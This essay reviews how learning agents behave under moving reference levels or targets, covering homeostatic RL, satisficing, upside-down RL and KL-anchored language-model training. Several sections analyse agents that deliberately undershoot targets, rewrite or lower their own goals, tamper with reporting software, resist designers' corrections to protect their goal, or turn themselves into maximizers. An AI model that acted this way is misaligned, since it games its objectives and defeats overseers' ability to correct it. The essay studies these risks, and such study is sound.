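The derivation applies to an agent that has finished learning and whose world stays the same. While the agent is still learning, or after the food moves, subtracting the expectation changes what it tries next. The experiments of Dubey and colleagues are mostly about this effect.

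### Paying an agent to meet its needs

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, exceeding the setpoint is worse than being exactly at it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give the example of a thirsty animal, which finds water rewarding until it reaches the setpoint and punishing after that.

Formally, this animal is also a maximizer. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations from the setpoint. They illustrate this with an hour's walk across hills from a drop-off point to a pickup point, where height represents the drive. The walker receives positive reward for descending and negative reward for climbing. With discounting, the walker does best to get down quickly and stay at the bottom as long as possible. Without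 it, only the heights at the start and finish matter, so a route over a deadly peak scores the same as one through the valley. The equivalence therefore holds only if $\gamma$ is less than 1.

The cap on drive-reduction reward, which is the starting drive, holds for any discount factor, as Metoyer proves. If $D_t$ is the drive at step $t$ and the episode lasts $T$ steps, the total discounted reward is

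$$D_0 - \Big[(1-\gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\big) + \gamma^{T-1}D_T\Big]$$

Nothing inside the square brackets can be negative, so the total never exceeds $D_0$. In Metoyer's runs with fast-growing needs, some agents repeatedly dropped a key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. Their average discounted return was −0.936. Their other needs kept growing in the meantime, and that growth reduced their reward.

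As the warehouse example showed, the cap survives a moving setpoint only if the formula also charges the agent for each rise. It does so if it takes the drive before a step, measured from the old setpoint, and subtracts the drive after it, measured from the new one. It doesn't if it measures the state before and after the step from the same setpoint and moves the setpoint only once the agent has its reward. The drive that a rise creates then never enters the score, and the undiscounted total becomes

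$$D_0 - D_T + \text{the sum of the drives that the rises created}$$

With a squared drive, an agent whose setpoint rises by $m$ each time it is satisfied receives a reward of $m^2$ a round, or $nm^2$ after $n$ rounds, even if it started with no need. Ten rises of one unit give a total reward of 10, while a single rise of ten units gives 100, so a squared drive rewards large jumps most. This would be an awkward property in an agent with any influence over its own setpoint.

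A programmer could remove the cap by accident. Keramati and Gutkin's formula scores an outcome by the drive just before and just after it, which is harmless in their model because the setpoint is fixed. If someone kept the formula but let the setpoint rise between outcomes, the agent would never lose reward for the rises.

Penalizing a program when its target rises also has a drawback. If the program is three units short and success immediately raises its target by three, it gains 9 points for closing the gap and then loses 9. If it stops one unit short, it gains 8 and loses nothing. A good learner would therefore tend to stay just below its target, which keeps the target from rising but means it never quite does its job.

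An agent's total reward can grow without limit even if its internal state stays bounded. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward for each portion of very tasty food. These bonuses could add up forever, so total reward no longer has a cap. The simulated animal still settles at a steady internal state somewhat above the setpoint, because the penalty for the next portion grows the further it overshoots.

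### A satisficer that ends up with the best

None of these agents ignores a surplus. The first three count it in full, and the drive-reducer treats it as an error. Simon's satisficer is indifferent to it, which makes the theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler more surprising. Their agent never tries to maximize its payoff. For each option, it goes through the occasions on which it chose that option and adds up the payoff minus its present aspiration level $H$:

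$$U = \sum (x - H)$$

An option it has never tried has a sum of zero. The agent always takes the option with the highest sum.

Suppose one option always pays 5 and another always pays 8, and the agent starts with the 5. If its aspiration level is fixed at 4, the sum for that option grows by 1 with each try. It always exceeds the untried option's sum of zero, so the agent never discovers the 8. If the level is 6, the first try leaves a sum of −1. The agent then switches to the other option, gets a sum of 2, and stays there.

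If the level is 9, both options fall short, the 5 by 4 each time and the 8 by 1. The agent always chooses the option with the smaller total shortfall so far, so it chooses the 8 four times for every 5 and averages 7.4 indefinitely. An aspiration level that is too high does less harm here than one that is too low, but it still keeps the agent from settling on the best option.

An aspiration level between the two payoffs makes satisficing the same as maximizing. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, note that only one option can satisfy an agent whose threshold lies above the second-best option's average, and that none can if the threshold exceeds the best option's average. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* uses the same sum as Gilboa and Schmeidler, but with a fixed level, and proves that the agent eventually settles on an option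 above that level if there is one. It also derives, with some approximations, that a level midway between the two best options keeps the agent's total loss finite however many choices it makes. But setting the level at 6 instead of 4 requires a rough idea of what the options pay, and without such information a learner's expected loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices.

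Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent needs no such knowledge because of how it revises its level. It usually moves the level towards the best average payoff so far, which they call "realistic", and occasionally sets it above that average, which they call "ambitious". They also count a very high starting level as ambitious.

Realism solves the problem with the level of 9 by lowering it towards 8, which shrinks the better option's shortfall. At 8.1, the 5 falls short by 3.1 and the 8 by only 0.1, so the agent chooses the 8 about 31 times as often as the 5. The 8's share of choices keeps rising towards 100 percent as the level falls further. Realism alone doesn't help the agent that starts at 4, because its level only rises to 5. That agent needs a jump to discover the 8.

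Repeated jumps in the reference level are more reliable than a high starting level. For any given set of payoffs, a high enough starting level leads the agent to the best option with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, but how high it must be depends on the payoffs. A start at 9 is high for payoffs of 5 and 8, but if the options paid 500 and 800, the agent would accept whichever it tried first. Repeated jumps work with probability 1 from any starting level and for any payoffs with a finite average and variance, provided that the jumps never stop but become so rare that their share of the agent's choices approaches zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler take this to mean that staying ambitious matters more than starting with high ambitions.

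Using sums instead of averages also matters, because an agent that chose by average payoff might drop a good option after a few unlucky tries and never go back to it. With sums, each disappointing result lowers the sum for the option in use, until the agent returns to options it had given up. The number of options must be finite, because otherwise there would always be another untried one with a sum of zero, and a disappointed agent would never stop searching.

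### Reaching the best without a jump

DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, get a similar result without jumps. Their agent knows the odds of each lottery on offer and picks the one most likely to meet its target, which is centred on the average of everything the agent has received so far. If every lottery's payoffs are spread symmetrically around their average, and some technical conditions hold, the target converges to the highest average available and the agent ends up picking a lottery with that average.

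This happens because the outcome of a symmetric lottery is above its average half the time. If the target is below the best average, only lotteries with averages above the target have a better than even chance of meeting it. The agent therefore picks one of these, and its target rises on average. If the target is above the best average, every lottery's average is below the target, so the target falls on average.

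Suppose lottery A pays 5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, lottery B pays 8 with a standard deviation of 6, and both follow bell curves. With a target of 4, A succeeds 84 percent of the time and B only 75 percent, so the agent chooses A. A's payoffs then raise the target towards 5. Once the target passes 4.4, B has the better chance, so the agent switches to B, whose payoffs raise the target towards 8. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent would need a jump in its target to leave an option that pays 5, but this agent can switch without one because it can compare the odds of lotteries it isn't playing.

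Without symmetry, the result can fail. DellaVigna and LiCalzi give the example of a lottery that pays 1 nine times in ten and 11 otherwise, for an average of 2. The alternative's payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. While the target is 1 or less, the first lottery always pays enough to meet it. Its occasional payoffs of 11 push the target above 1, and the second lottery is then more likely to meet it. But the second lottery's lower average brings the target back down, so the agent switches back and forth forever, in longer and longer cycles. In another of their examples, the target converges but the agent settles on the lottery with the lower average. They also cite a model by Börgers and Sarin in which success and failure only shift the agent's probabilities of choosing each option, and choices usually fail to converge on the best one.

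Gilboa and Schmeidler's result also depends on treating the options as unrelated. But a shopkeeper who does badly at a price of 20 dollars will also think worse of a price of 19. Guerdjikova (2008), in *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, applied their rule for aspirations to options that resemble one another and showed that the agent in general no longer ends up choosing the best one. If similarity is a concave function, in the limit the agent chooses only options at the edges of the range.

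An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a shop can charge 10, 15 or 20 dollars and earns 5, 8 or 5 dollars a day respectively. A disappointing day at one price counts as 0.8 of a bad day against a neighbouring price and 0.5 against the price at the other end. After ten disappointing days at 10 dollars and ten at 20, each of those prices has the equivalent of 15 bad days counted against it. The middle price has 16, although the shopkeeper has never tried it, so she goes on alternating between the two worst prices. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the end prices would have 14 bad days against them and the middle one 12, so she would try it. Guerdjikova restores the result in a similar way, by adding convex regions to the similarity function, though she also has to change the rule for aspirations.

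### What still sets it apart

Where these theorems hold, they describe how often an agent chooses each option in the long run, but they don't show that it has acquired a maximizer's preferences. DellaVigna and LiCalzi stress that their agent never becomes indifferent to risk, even though its choices eventually look that way. Suppose its target has settled at 8, which B meets half the time, and someone offers it a new lottery that pays 8.5 with a 60 percent chance and nothing otherwise. The agent takes the new lottery because it is more likely to meet the target, whereas a maximizer of average payoff would stay with B because the new lottery pays only 5.1 on average.

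An agent that ignores or dislikes a surplus also gains nothing now from exceeding its current level. Suppose the warehouse program has 103 units and a target of 103 when a supplier offers 3,000 more at half price. The program gains nothing by buying them. A program that maximized stock would take them all and fill a 3,100-unit warehouse that evening. The program with the rising target also reaches 3,100 units, but only after about a thousand successful evenings, so the owner has more than two and a half years to notice.

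Impatience can have a similar effect in an agent that does count the surplus. Dubey and colleagues' agent has an effective discount factor of 0.495, so it has little reason to gather anything it won't use within a few steps, although it always prefers more reward to less. An open-ended goal and a habit of stockpiling can each occur without the other.

The warehouse program's restraint depends on its judging each evening by that evening's target. If its score also includes future errors, and it can predict that the target will pass 400 within a hundred successes, accepting the supplier's offer could improve its score. A few hundred cheap units would put it over its target tonight but prevent shortfalls for months. The program would then have a reason to acquire resources well before it needs them, and possibly to interfere with the rule that raises its target.

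## Would an agent that foresees the drift resist it?

The warehouse program could prepare for a rising target or interfere with it only if it could predict the rise. Suppose an agent's reference level is 10 now, and its next level will be five more than whatever it achieves this time. It can easily reach 10 now, but it can't get more than 12 next time. Its loss each time is the square of its error.

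A short-sighted agent takes 10 and loses nothing. Its next level is 15, it gets 12, and it loses 9. An agent that plans ahead picks the present outcome $x$ that minimizes the two losses together:

$$(10-x)^2 + (x+5-12)^2$$

The best choice is 8.5. This leaves the agent 1.5 short now and sets the next level at 13.5, where it is 1.5 short again. It loses 2.25 each time, or 4.5 in total. The agent deliberately misses a target it could have reached because doing so keeps the next one lower.

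The agent holds back only because 15 is out of reach. If it could get 20 next time, it would take 10 now and 15 later, lose nothing, and have no reason to slow the rise. An agent that looked further ahead would foresee levels of 20 and then 25 and start to hold back earlier. Discounting the later loss weakens this restraint. If that loss counts half as much, the agent takes 9 instead of 8.5.

### Habits that people don't see coming

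Economists call it habit formation when consuming more now makes a person value further consumption more later. In a model from *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003), a person's satisfaction each year depends on how far her spending exceeds her habit, and the habit moves part of the way toward what she spends. The habit is a reference level that adapts without a margin.

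Suppose a woman has 120,000 dollars to spend over three years. She starts with no habit, her habit closes half the gap to her spending each year, and her satisfaction is the logarithm of the amount by which her spending exceeds her habit. Her best plan is to spend about 20,000 dollars in the first year, 37,000 in the second and 63,000 in the third, which keeps her spending above her rising habit. She starts low because first-year spending raises the habit against which she judges both later years.

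People probably don't plan this well. Loewenstein and colleagues define projection bias as the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will. If $u(c,s)$ is the true satisfaction from consuming $c$ with habit $s$, a person whose habit is now $s'$ predicts

$$(1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s')$$

The woman predicts her future tastes correctly when $\alpha = 0$ and expects them not to change when $\alpha = 1$. If $\alpha$ is one half, she plans to spend about 26,000, 38,000 and 56,000 dollars in successive years. A year later her habit is stronger than she allowed for, so she raises the second year's spending to 39,000. Loewenstein and colleagues prove that this kind of bias makes people plan to spend too early whenever the best plan doesn't begin with breaking a habit. They also show that, with three periods and a growing habit, extra income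 becomes more valuable to a person than she expected. She may therefore work more or retire later than she planned, but they are cautious about this point and cite evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well.

If the two-period agent expects only half of the coming rise in its reference level, it takes 9.8 and loses 7.88 in total. This partial forecast gives it only a quarter of the benefit of foreseeing the whole rise.

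Some of the best evidence for projection bias concerns hunger. Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack they would receive a week later. Among those who could expect to be full when it arrived, 42 percent of those who were hungry when choosing picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 percent of those who had just eaten. Slower changes show a similar pattern. Patients who received a kidney transplant had overestimated what their quality of life would be a year later, and patients who did not receive one had underestimated it. But these patients were predicting their quality of life, not what they would count as enough.

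Direct evidence of habits in spending is also weak. Dynan found no sign of habit formation in data on household food spending. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that people who don't foresee their habits won't adjust their spending in advance, so their habits wouldn't show up clearly in such data. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test. The theory also predicts that people will save less than planned while their wealth is rising and more than planned while it is falling. This prediction is more useful because a simple lack of self-control wouldn't lead people to save more than planned.

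### Lowering the level to meet the state

An agent that loses points for its error can also reduce the error by lowering its reference level. Loewenstein and colleagues' model allows a limited version of this, in which a person who starts with a habit she can't afford may do best to cut her spending early and let the habit fade. An agent that can edit its own target can do this faster. If the warehouse program has 92 units and a target of 100, it can change the target to 92. As long as each evening's score depends on that evening's target, this removes the error without ordering anything.

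*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this. Its example is a program that earns reward for winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal. If the program judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then, its best policy is to adopt a goal that every situation satisfies perfectly, so it no longer needs to play well. The worst outcome discussed in the paper is a program that cares only about surviving to enjoy its new goal. This could make it hard to stop, though it might also be indifferent to being switched off.

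An AI system can lower a person's standard in the same way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging better habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with the diet she had wanted to change.

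Gershman describes an agent that chooses its own goals by expected surprise. He requires that the measure used to choose goals be hard to satisfy by self-deception, because otherwise the agent could make itself find every state rewarding. He argues that surprise meets this requirement because an agent that made everything rewarding would soon expect the reward, and its surprise would fall to zero. If it learned more slowly to stay surprised, it would achieve less value.

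The second part of this defence depends on how the agent is built. If an agent that has mastered a route could reset its expectation from 0.81 to 0.2 and still remember the way, it would get 0.61 of surprise every time it walked there. Low expectations reduce the value it gets only if it needs accurate expectations to find its way. Gershman's measure is therefore hard to cheat by inflating rewards, but easier to cheat by lowering expectations if the agent can still remember what to do.

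### An action that resets the needs

Metoyer's agents had another easy way to satisfy themselves, which was to reset their needs to zero. In these preregistered experiments, published in November 2026, 2 of 80 runs mastered the locked-door task with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

An agent that planned well would have used the reset and still solved the task. Metoyer found a route on each of 200 sampled layouts that reached the goal with one or two resets and earned at least 1.46. An unsuccessful episode could earn at most 0.75, and the trained agents earned about 0.7. Their choices among the seven actions stayed close to random, so they had learned little about either the task or the reset. In some settings, they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would.

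Metoyer suggests, but didn't test, that random behaviour already met the agent's needs too well. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps, which would keep its needs low and earn most of the available relief. These frequent small rewards might then have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Charging for the reset restored performance. In one of the settings, Metoyer trained 20 agents at each of several prices:

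| Price per reset | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

He had predicted that only 3 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1 for using the reset. In a smaller version of the task that he could solve exactly, the best policy stopped using the reset once the penalty passed about 0.011, so 0.1 was well above what a reset was worth.

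The action changed the agents' needs and left the setpoint at zero. It was like taking a pill that removes hunger, whereas lowering a setpoint would be more like becoming content to be hungry. The same penalty might not deter an agent from changing its setpoint, because the action's effect wears off as the needs grow back, while a lower setpoint can last. Suppose the warehouse can never get more than 92 units and its target is 100. With squared errors, it loses 64 points an evening, or a discounted total of 6,400 if $\gamma = 0.99$. A penalty for lowering the target would have to exceed 6,400 points to stop the program from doing it once.

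### Would it protect the goal it has?

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would resist changes to its goal, since the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) supports him with a proof that an agent won't alter its goal if it changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and prove that an agent makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal, provided it judges the future by that goal and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. In their example, a chess program wouldn't switch to a goal that is always satisfied, because it would then win fewer games. An agent that doesn't foresee the effect of a change is indifferent to it and might damage itself by accident.

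The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a program that doesn't change its goal might still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report wins.

Whether the agent would resist the drift depends on what counts as its present goal. Suppose the two-period agent judges both outcomes by its present level of 10. If it leaves the updating rule in place, its later self will aim for 15 and get 12, which is two more than it now wants. It will therefore delete the rule if it can, and get 10 both times. But the rule could be part of the goal. Everitt and colleagues let a goal depend on everything the agent has done and observed, so "five more than last time" can belong to one unchanging goal. An agent with that goal would protect the rule, and would still stop at 8.5 to keep the next level down.

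Protecting the present goal has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent would resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in the goal, and that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually would have a reason to stop learning. Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem in systems that serve people. A therapy chatbot that judges everything by a user's initial preferences may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user endorsed at first but would otherwise have come to question. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

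*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goal. An agent that drops a goal fails to achieve it later, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it never neglects the means to a goal it has at the time. On this view, the warehouse program makes no mistake in letting its target drift, as long as it pursues each evening's target that evening.

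In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic replies with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. She knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up a necessary means of getting one. This seems right if Marian cares about how the wall ends up. If she only wants to satisfy whatever goal she has each day, she loses nothing by not preserving this one.

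In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors accepts that AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases it toward preserving them. This bias is weaker than the drive Omohundro described, but it suggests that goal protection isn't limited to a few carefully chosen goals.

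### Would a satisficer stay one?

An agent could keep a bounded goal and still start maximizing. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong considers a satisficer, an agent whose goal is met once the expected amount of something reaches a threshold. A maximizer of the same quantity would get at least as much on average, so a satisficer that can easily rewrite itself could reach its threshold by becoming one. Unless its goal penalizes the change, it has no reason to remain a satisficer.

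A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of Sally, who is content with an expected nine paperclips. She enters a game show in which a coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to the next round. There she will be offered nine, and if she refuses, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and could expect nine, which meets it.

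Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a strategy for the whole show in advance, including refusing the first offer. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer who plans this way already behaves like a maximizer. This conclusion is too strong, because when several strategies meet the threshold, Sally can still choose among them as a satisficer would.

A more effective reply is to count too many paperclips as a failure. If Sally scores one point for ending up with between eight and eleven paperclips and nothing otherwise, a version of her that collected as many as possible would usually overshoot, so she has a reason to stay as she is. Armstrong answers that this is just a maximizer with a bounded payoff, which is true but doesn't restore her reason to collect more. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes research on a related kind of agent, which tries to make the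 expected value of some quantity equal a given target. If Sally's target were an expected value of exactly 8.5 paperclips, becoming a maximizer would make her miss it.

A rising threshold strengthens Armstrong's argument. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally can enter the show as a satisficer and be content. If an earlier success has raised her threshold to 9, she has a reason to rewrite herself as a maximizer. The maximizer has no threshold that could later fall and undo the change.

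### What the agent is charged for

An agent that foresees the drift may lower, hold or raise its reference level, depending on how the level affects its score. Suppose the warehouse program has 100 units and a target of 100, can store up to 110 units, and can choose its next target.

If the agent loses points only for missing the target in force each evening, it has no reason to choose a high target. Any delivery might fail, so a target below its present stock is safer than one above it. If the agent instead judges every future evening by today's target of 100, it will keep that target and remove any rule that would raise it.

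If the program's reward is the square of each shortfall it closes and it loses nothing when the target rises, it will choose 110, because squaring favors large jumps. A program that could also rent more space would have a reason to do so, because more storage would let it create a larger gap to close.

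## What happens when learning agents are given moving reference levels?

Researchers who train agents with moving reference levels have mostly controlled the level themselves, either by setting it by hand or by using a rule in the training program to move it. In these experiments, a rising level can help an agent learn without the agent learning any rule for raising it.

### An aspiration level in a small world

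In the main early study, by Dubey and colleagues, agents compare each task reward with their own expectations and with an aspiration level $\rho$. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights on the reward and the two comparisons, and about 20 aspiration levels. For each type of agent, they reported the setting that gave the highest average task reward over 100 versions of a world.

The basic world was a walled grid of 7 by 7 squares. One square held food, worth 1 point for each step the agent spent there. A few others held poison, worth −1, or traps that were hard to leave. The best route from the start to the food took about 12 steps. The table gives the average task reward that each type of agent collected in its lifetime:

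| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Dubey and colleagues use a row of four squares to explain why comparison helps. The agent starts at the left end, the food is at the right end, and all the agent's values start at zero. An agent that learns only from the task reward gets nothing on the empty squares, so it wanders at random until it reaches the food. With an aspiration level of 0.95, each step on an empty square scores −0.95. The square the agent has just tried then looks worse than one it hasn't tried, so it moves on. At the food it scores 0.05, and it stays there.

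Subtracting a constant reference level from the reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing problem, so comparison can help only while the agent is still learning. It has the same effect as starting with a high value estimate for every untried action. Adding $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ to all of the agent's values turns its learning rule into the ordinary rule for task reward, except that every value starts at $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ instead of zero. For example, the starting value is 90 when $\rho = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. With a fixed level and an unbroken lifetime, comparison is therefore equivalent to optimistic starting values. Dubey and colleagues report that it can't be reduced to them, but any difference they found in that case may come from the starting values they tried.

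Lower values also help an agent give up on a place where the food used to be. Suppose the food disappears after the agent has fully learned the value of staying there, and each visit moves that value a tenth of the way to its new estimate. If the agent learns only from the task reward, the value starts at 100 and falls by 0.1 percent per visit, so halving it takes almost 700 visits. With comparison, the value falls from 5 to zero in 52 visits, and adding expectation as well means it falls from 1.04 to zero in seven visits.

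### Levels that are too high

An aspiration level can also be too low or too high for the environment. At a level of −0.1, every empty square scores 0.1 and the agent may never look for food. If the level is too high, the agent can learn to avoid the food.

Dubey and colleagues saw this in a 13-by-13 grid, where the agent went back to the start each time it ate the food. Each return lowered the value of the starting square, until reaching the food meant going back to a square the agent valued very poorly. In one run, the agent learned to take three steps to the food from the square next to it, instead of one. In the row of four squares, an agent with a reference level of 0.6, three times the best level, had the right policy at step 20, had lost it by step 60 and regained it by step 100.

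Adding expectation limits the damage, because an agent that already expects a bad score is less disappointed by it. If a square scored −0.6 forever, comparison alone would push its value towards −60, but an equal weight on expectation would stop it at about −0.59. Expectation does this by shortening the agent's horizon, which also makes the agent impatient.

Dubey and colleagues also tried lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life. They say this agent did better than one with a fixed level and better than one that also used expectation. But they report the same score for it as for the agent with expectation, 145.15 with a standard deviation of 11.13. The exact match suggests a copying error, so the comparison between those two is unreliable, and the gain over the fixed level, which scored 132.16, is uncertain. If there was a gain, it came from lowering the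 aspiration level.

### Levels that rise on a schedule

Rising levels did help in simpler tasks, in which the agent chose 5,000 times among ten options with random rewards. The best option gave an average reward of 1, and the others averaged between −1 and 0.9. An agent that learned only from the task reward collected a total of 4,384, and one with a fixed level of 3.5 collected 4,649. Raising the level from 2 to 3.5 early in the agent's life increased the total to 4,796. A standard method that favours little-tried options did better still, with 4,876.

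In another version, the options' average payoffs drifted randomly throughout. The best schedule that Dubey and colleagues found for the reference level started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 with every choice. It earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for task reward alone and 30,880 for a fixed level.

The steadily rising reference level makes neglected options look better, because the agent judges each payoff against the level at the time. If it last tried an option 200 choices ago, when the level was one unit lower, its estimate for that option gets a one-unit advantage over its estimate for the option it is using now. This advantage grows until the agent tries the neglected option again.

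The aspiration level ends at 26.5, although the best of ten such options would typically yield a reward of only about 11. The agent can't come close to this level, but that does no harm because its choices depend only on how the options compare. It checks the alternatives more often than an ordinary maximizer, but it doesn't pursue reward any more strongly.

When all ten options gave nearly the same reward, comparing rewards with a reference level brought no benefit. The agent with a fixed level of 3.5 collected 4,786, and the one without a level collected 4,792. Yet the agent with the level scored about −2.5 on a typical choice. Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's score as its happiness and describe this agent as constantly dissatisfied. Equating score with happiness is an assumption, and the result isn't evidence about rising aims because the level never moved. *Exploration Through Introspection*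 (2026) extends this work with agents that estimate their own aversive, pain-like internal state and explore more because of it. One of these agents also performed well while its measured well-being stayed negative.

The study's main limit is that the designer supplied every aspiration level and schedule after searching over whole lifetimes of results. An agent in a new world has no such results to use, and the best fixed levels for comparison alone ranged from 0.9 in one grid to 0.001 in another. The agents' success also didn't raise their levels, since the upward schedules would have continued even if an agent had failed at every step.

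### Commands that rise with the best results

In upside-down reinforcement learning, success raises the target. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving an agent a target reward as an input instead of having it predict rewards. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a working algorithm. A typical command is to obtain a total reward of $R$ in the next $H$ steps.

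The agent learns from its own past episodes, since an episode that earned 40 points is a correct example of how to earn 40 points. For each situation and command, a neural network estimates how often each action came first in episodes that met the command. If one action earns 2 points and another earns 1, an agent commanded to earn 1 point takes the second action, while a maximizer would take the first.

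A loop around this network makes it improve:

1. The program plays some episodes at random and stores them.
2. It trains the network on the stored episodes, using the total that each one went on to earn as the command.
3. It selects the best episodes and works out the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of their totals.
4. It draws new commands at random from the range between $M$ and $M+S$ and plays new episodes. After each step, it subtracts the reward just earned from the total still wanted.
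5. It stores the new episodes, keeps only the best, and goes back to step 2.

The average new command is half a standard deviation above the average of the best episodes. This difference is the margin in the updating rule, and it depends on how much the results vary. Suppose the best episodes average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the agent earns exactly the total each command specifies, and the new episodes replace the old ones. The new totals average 105, but their standard deviation is only 2.9, so the next commands lie between 105 and 107.9. The commands soon settle at about 107. If results also scatter around each command with a standard deviation of 10, the margin stays at about 5. This chance variation then drives the commands upward, as it did for the ratchet with unequal rates, for as long as higher commands bring higher results.

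In a lunar-landing game, the algorithm did about as well as one standard reward-maximizing method and worse than another, and in a game called TakeCover it comfortably beat both. But the trained network did not itself maximize reward. When Srivastava and colleagues asked a trained lunar-landing agent for a range of total rewards, the totals it earned followed the totals they requested, with a correlation of about 0.98. The agent's reward therefore stops rising when the operator stops raising the command.

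That control can weaken during training. Some agents failed to earn very low totals when told to, and keeping only the best episodes makes this failure more likely because the program discards the examples of how to earn low totals.

Rising commands can also lead this kind of agent to take bad gambles. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 90, and another gives 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every past episode with a reward of 100 began with the gamble, so an agent commanded to get 100 will gamble every time and average 10. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that learning from hindsight doesn't find the best way to meet a command when outcomes involve chance. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) makes the stronger claim that learning can fail to converge in such environments.

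In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents on commands that specify how the total reward should compare with a given number. A command to earn more than 100 is closer to Simon's aspiration level than a command to earn exactly 100, which works like a setpoint.

### A limit that moves when the model reaches it

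Developers often train language models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. Because a model can drift a long way in pursuit of a score, many developers subtract a penalty for its distance from a reference policy:

$$\text{average score} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if the two give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), the reference is almost always the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty therefore pulls the current model towards that earlier version.

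A fixed anchor does seem to limit how far a model drifts. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that a strong penalty keeps a model's expressed values close to where they started, while a weak one lets them move further. In an experiment from *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), a small model's distance from its fixed reference levelled off at about 0.43. With a different algorithm and no reference anchor, the distance rose from 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 rounds and was still rising. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the anchor may not explain the whole gap.

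A fixed anchor can also hold back improvements that the developer wants. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small NVIDIA reasoning model on maths, coding, puzzles and other tasks in eight consecutive runs. As training went on, the penalty for moving away from the reference model came to dominate, and the model stopped improving or its test scores dropped sharply. Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and continued training. The final model scored 14.7 percent higher than the original on maths and 54.8 percent higher on logic puzzles.

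It is unclear how much of this came from moving the reference. At each reset, Liu and colleagues also restarted the optimizer, the part of the program that turns scores into changes to the model, and sometimes changed other settings. Their penalty was also very small, with $\beta = 0.0001$.

Still, the effect of replacing the reference is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model can give one of two answers to a question, and the better answer scores $\Delta r$ more. If the model gives the better answer with probability $p$, its log-odds are $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out, the best policy under the penalty has log-odds of

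$$\delta = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds of the reference. If the reference gives the better answer 10 percent of the time and $\Delta r/\beta = 1$, training raises this to 23 percent and then stops, however long it goes on. If the developer makes the result the new reference, the same training raises it to 45 percent, and further replacements raise it to 69, 86 and 94 percent.

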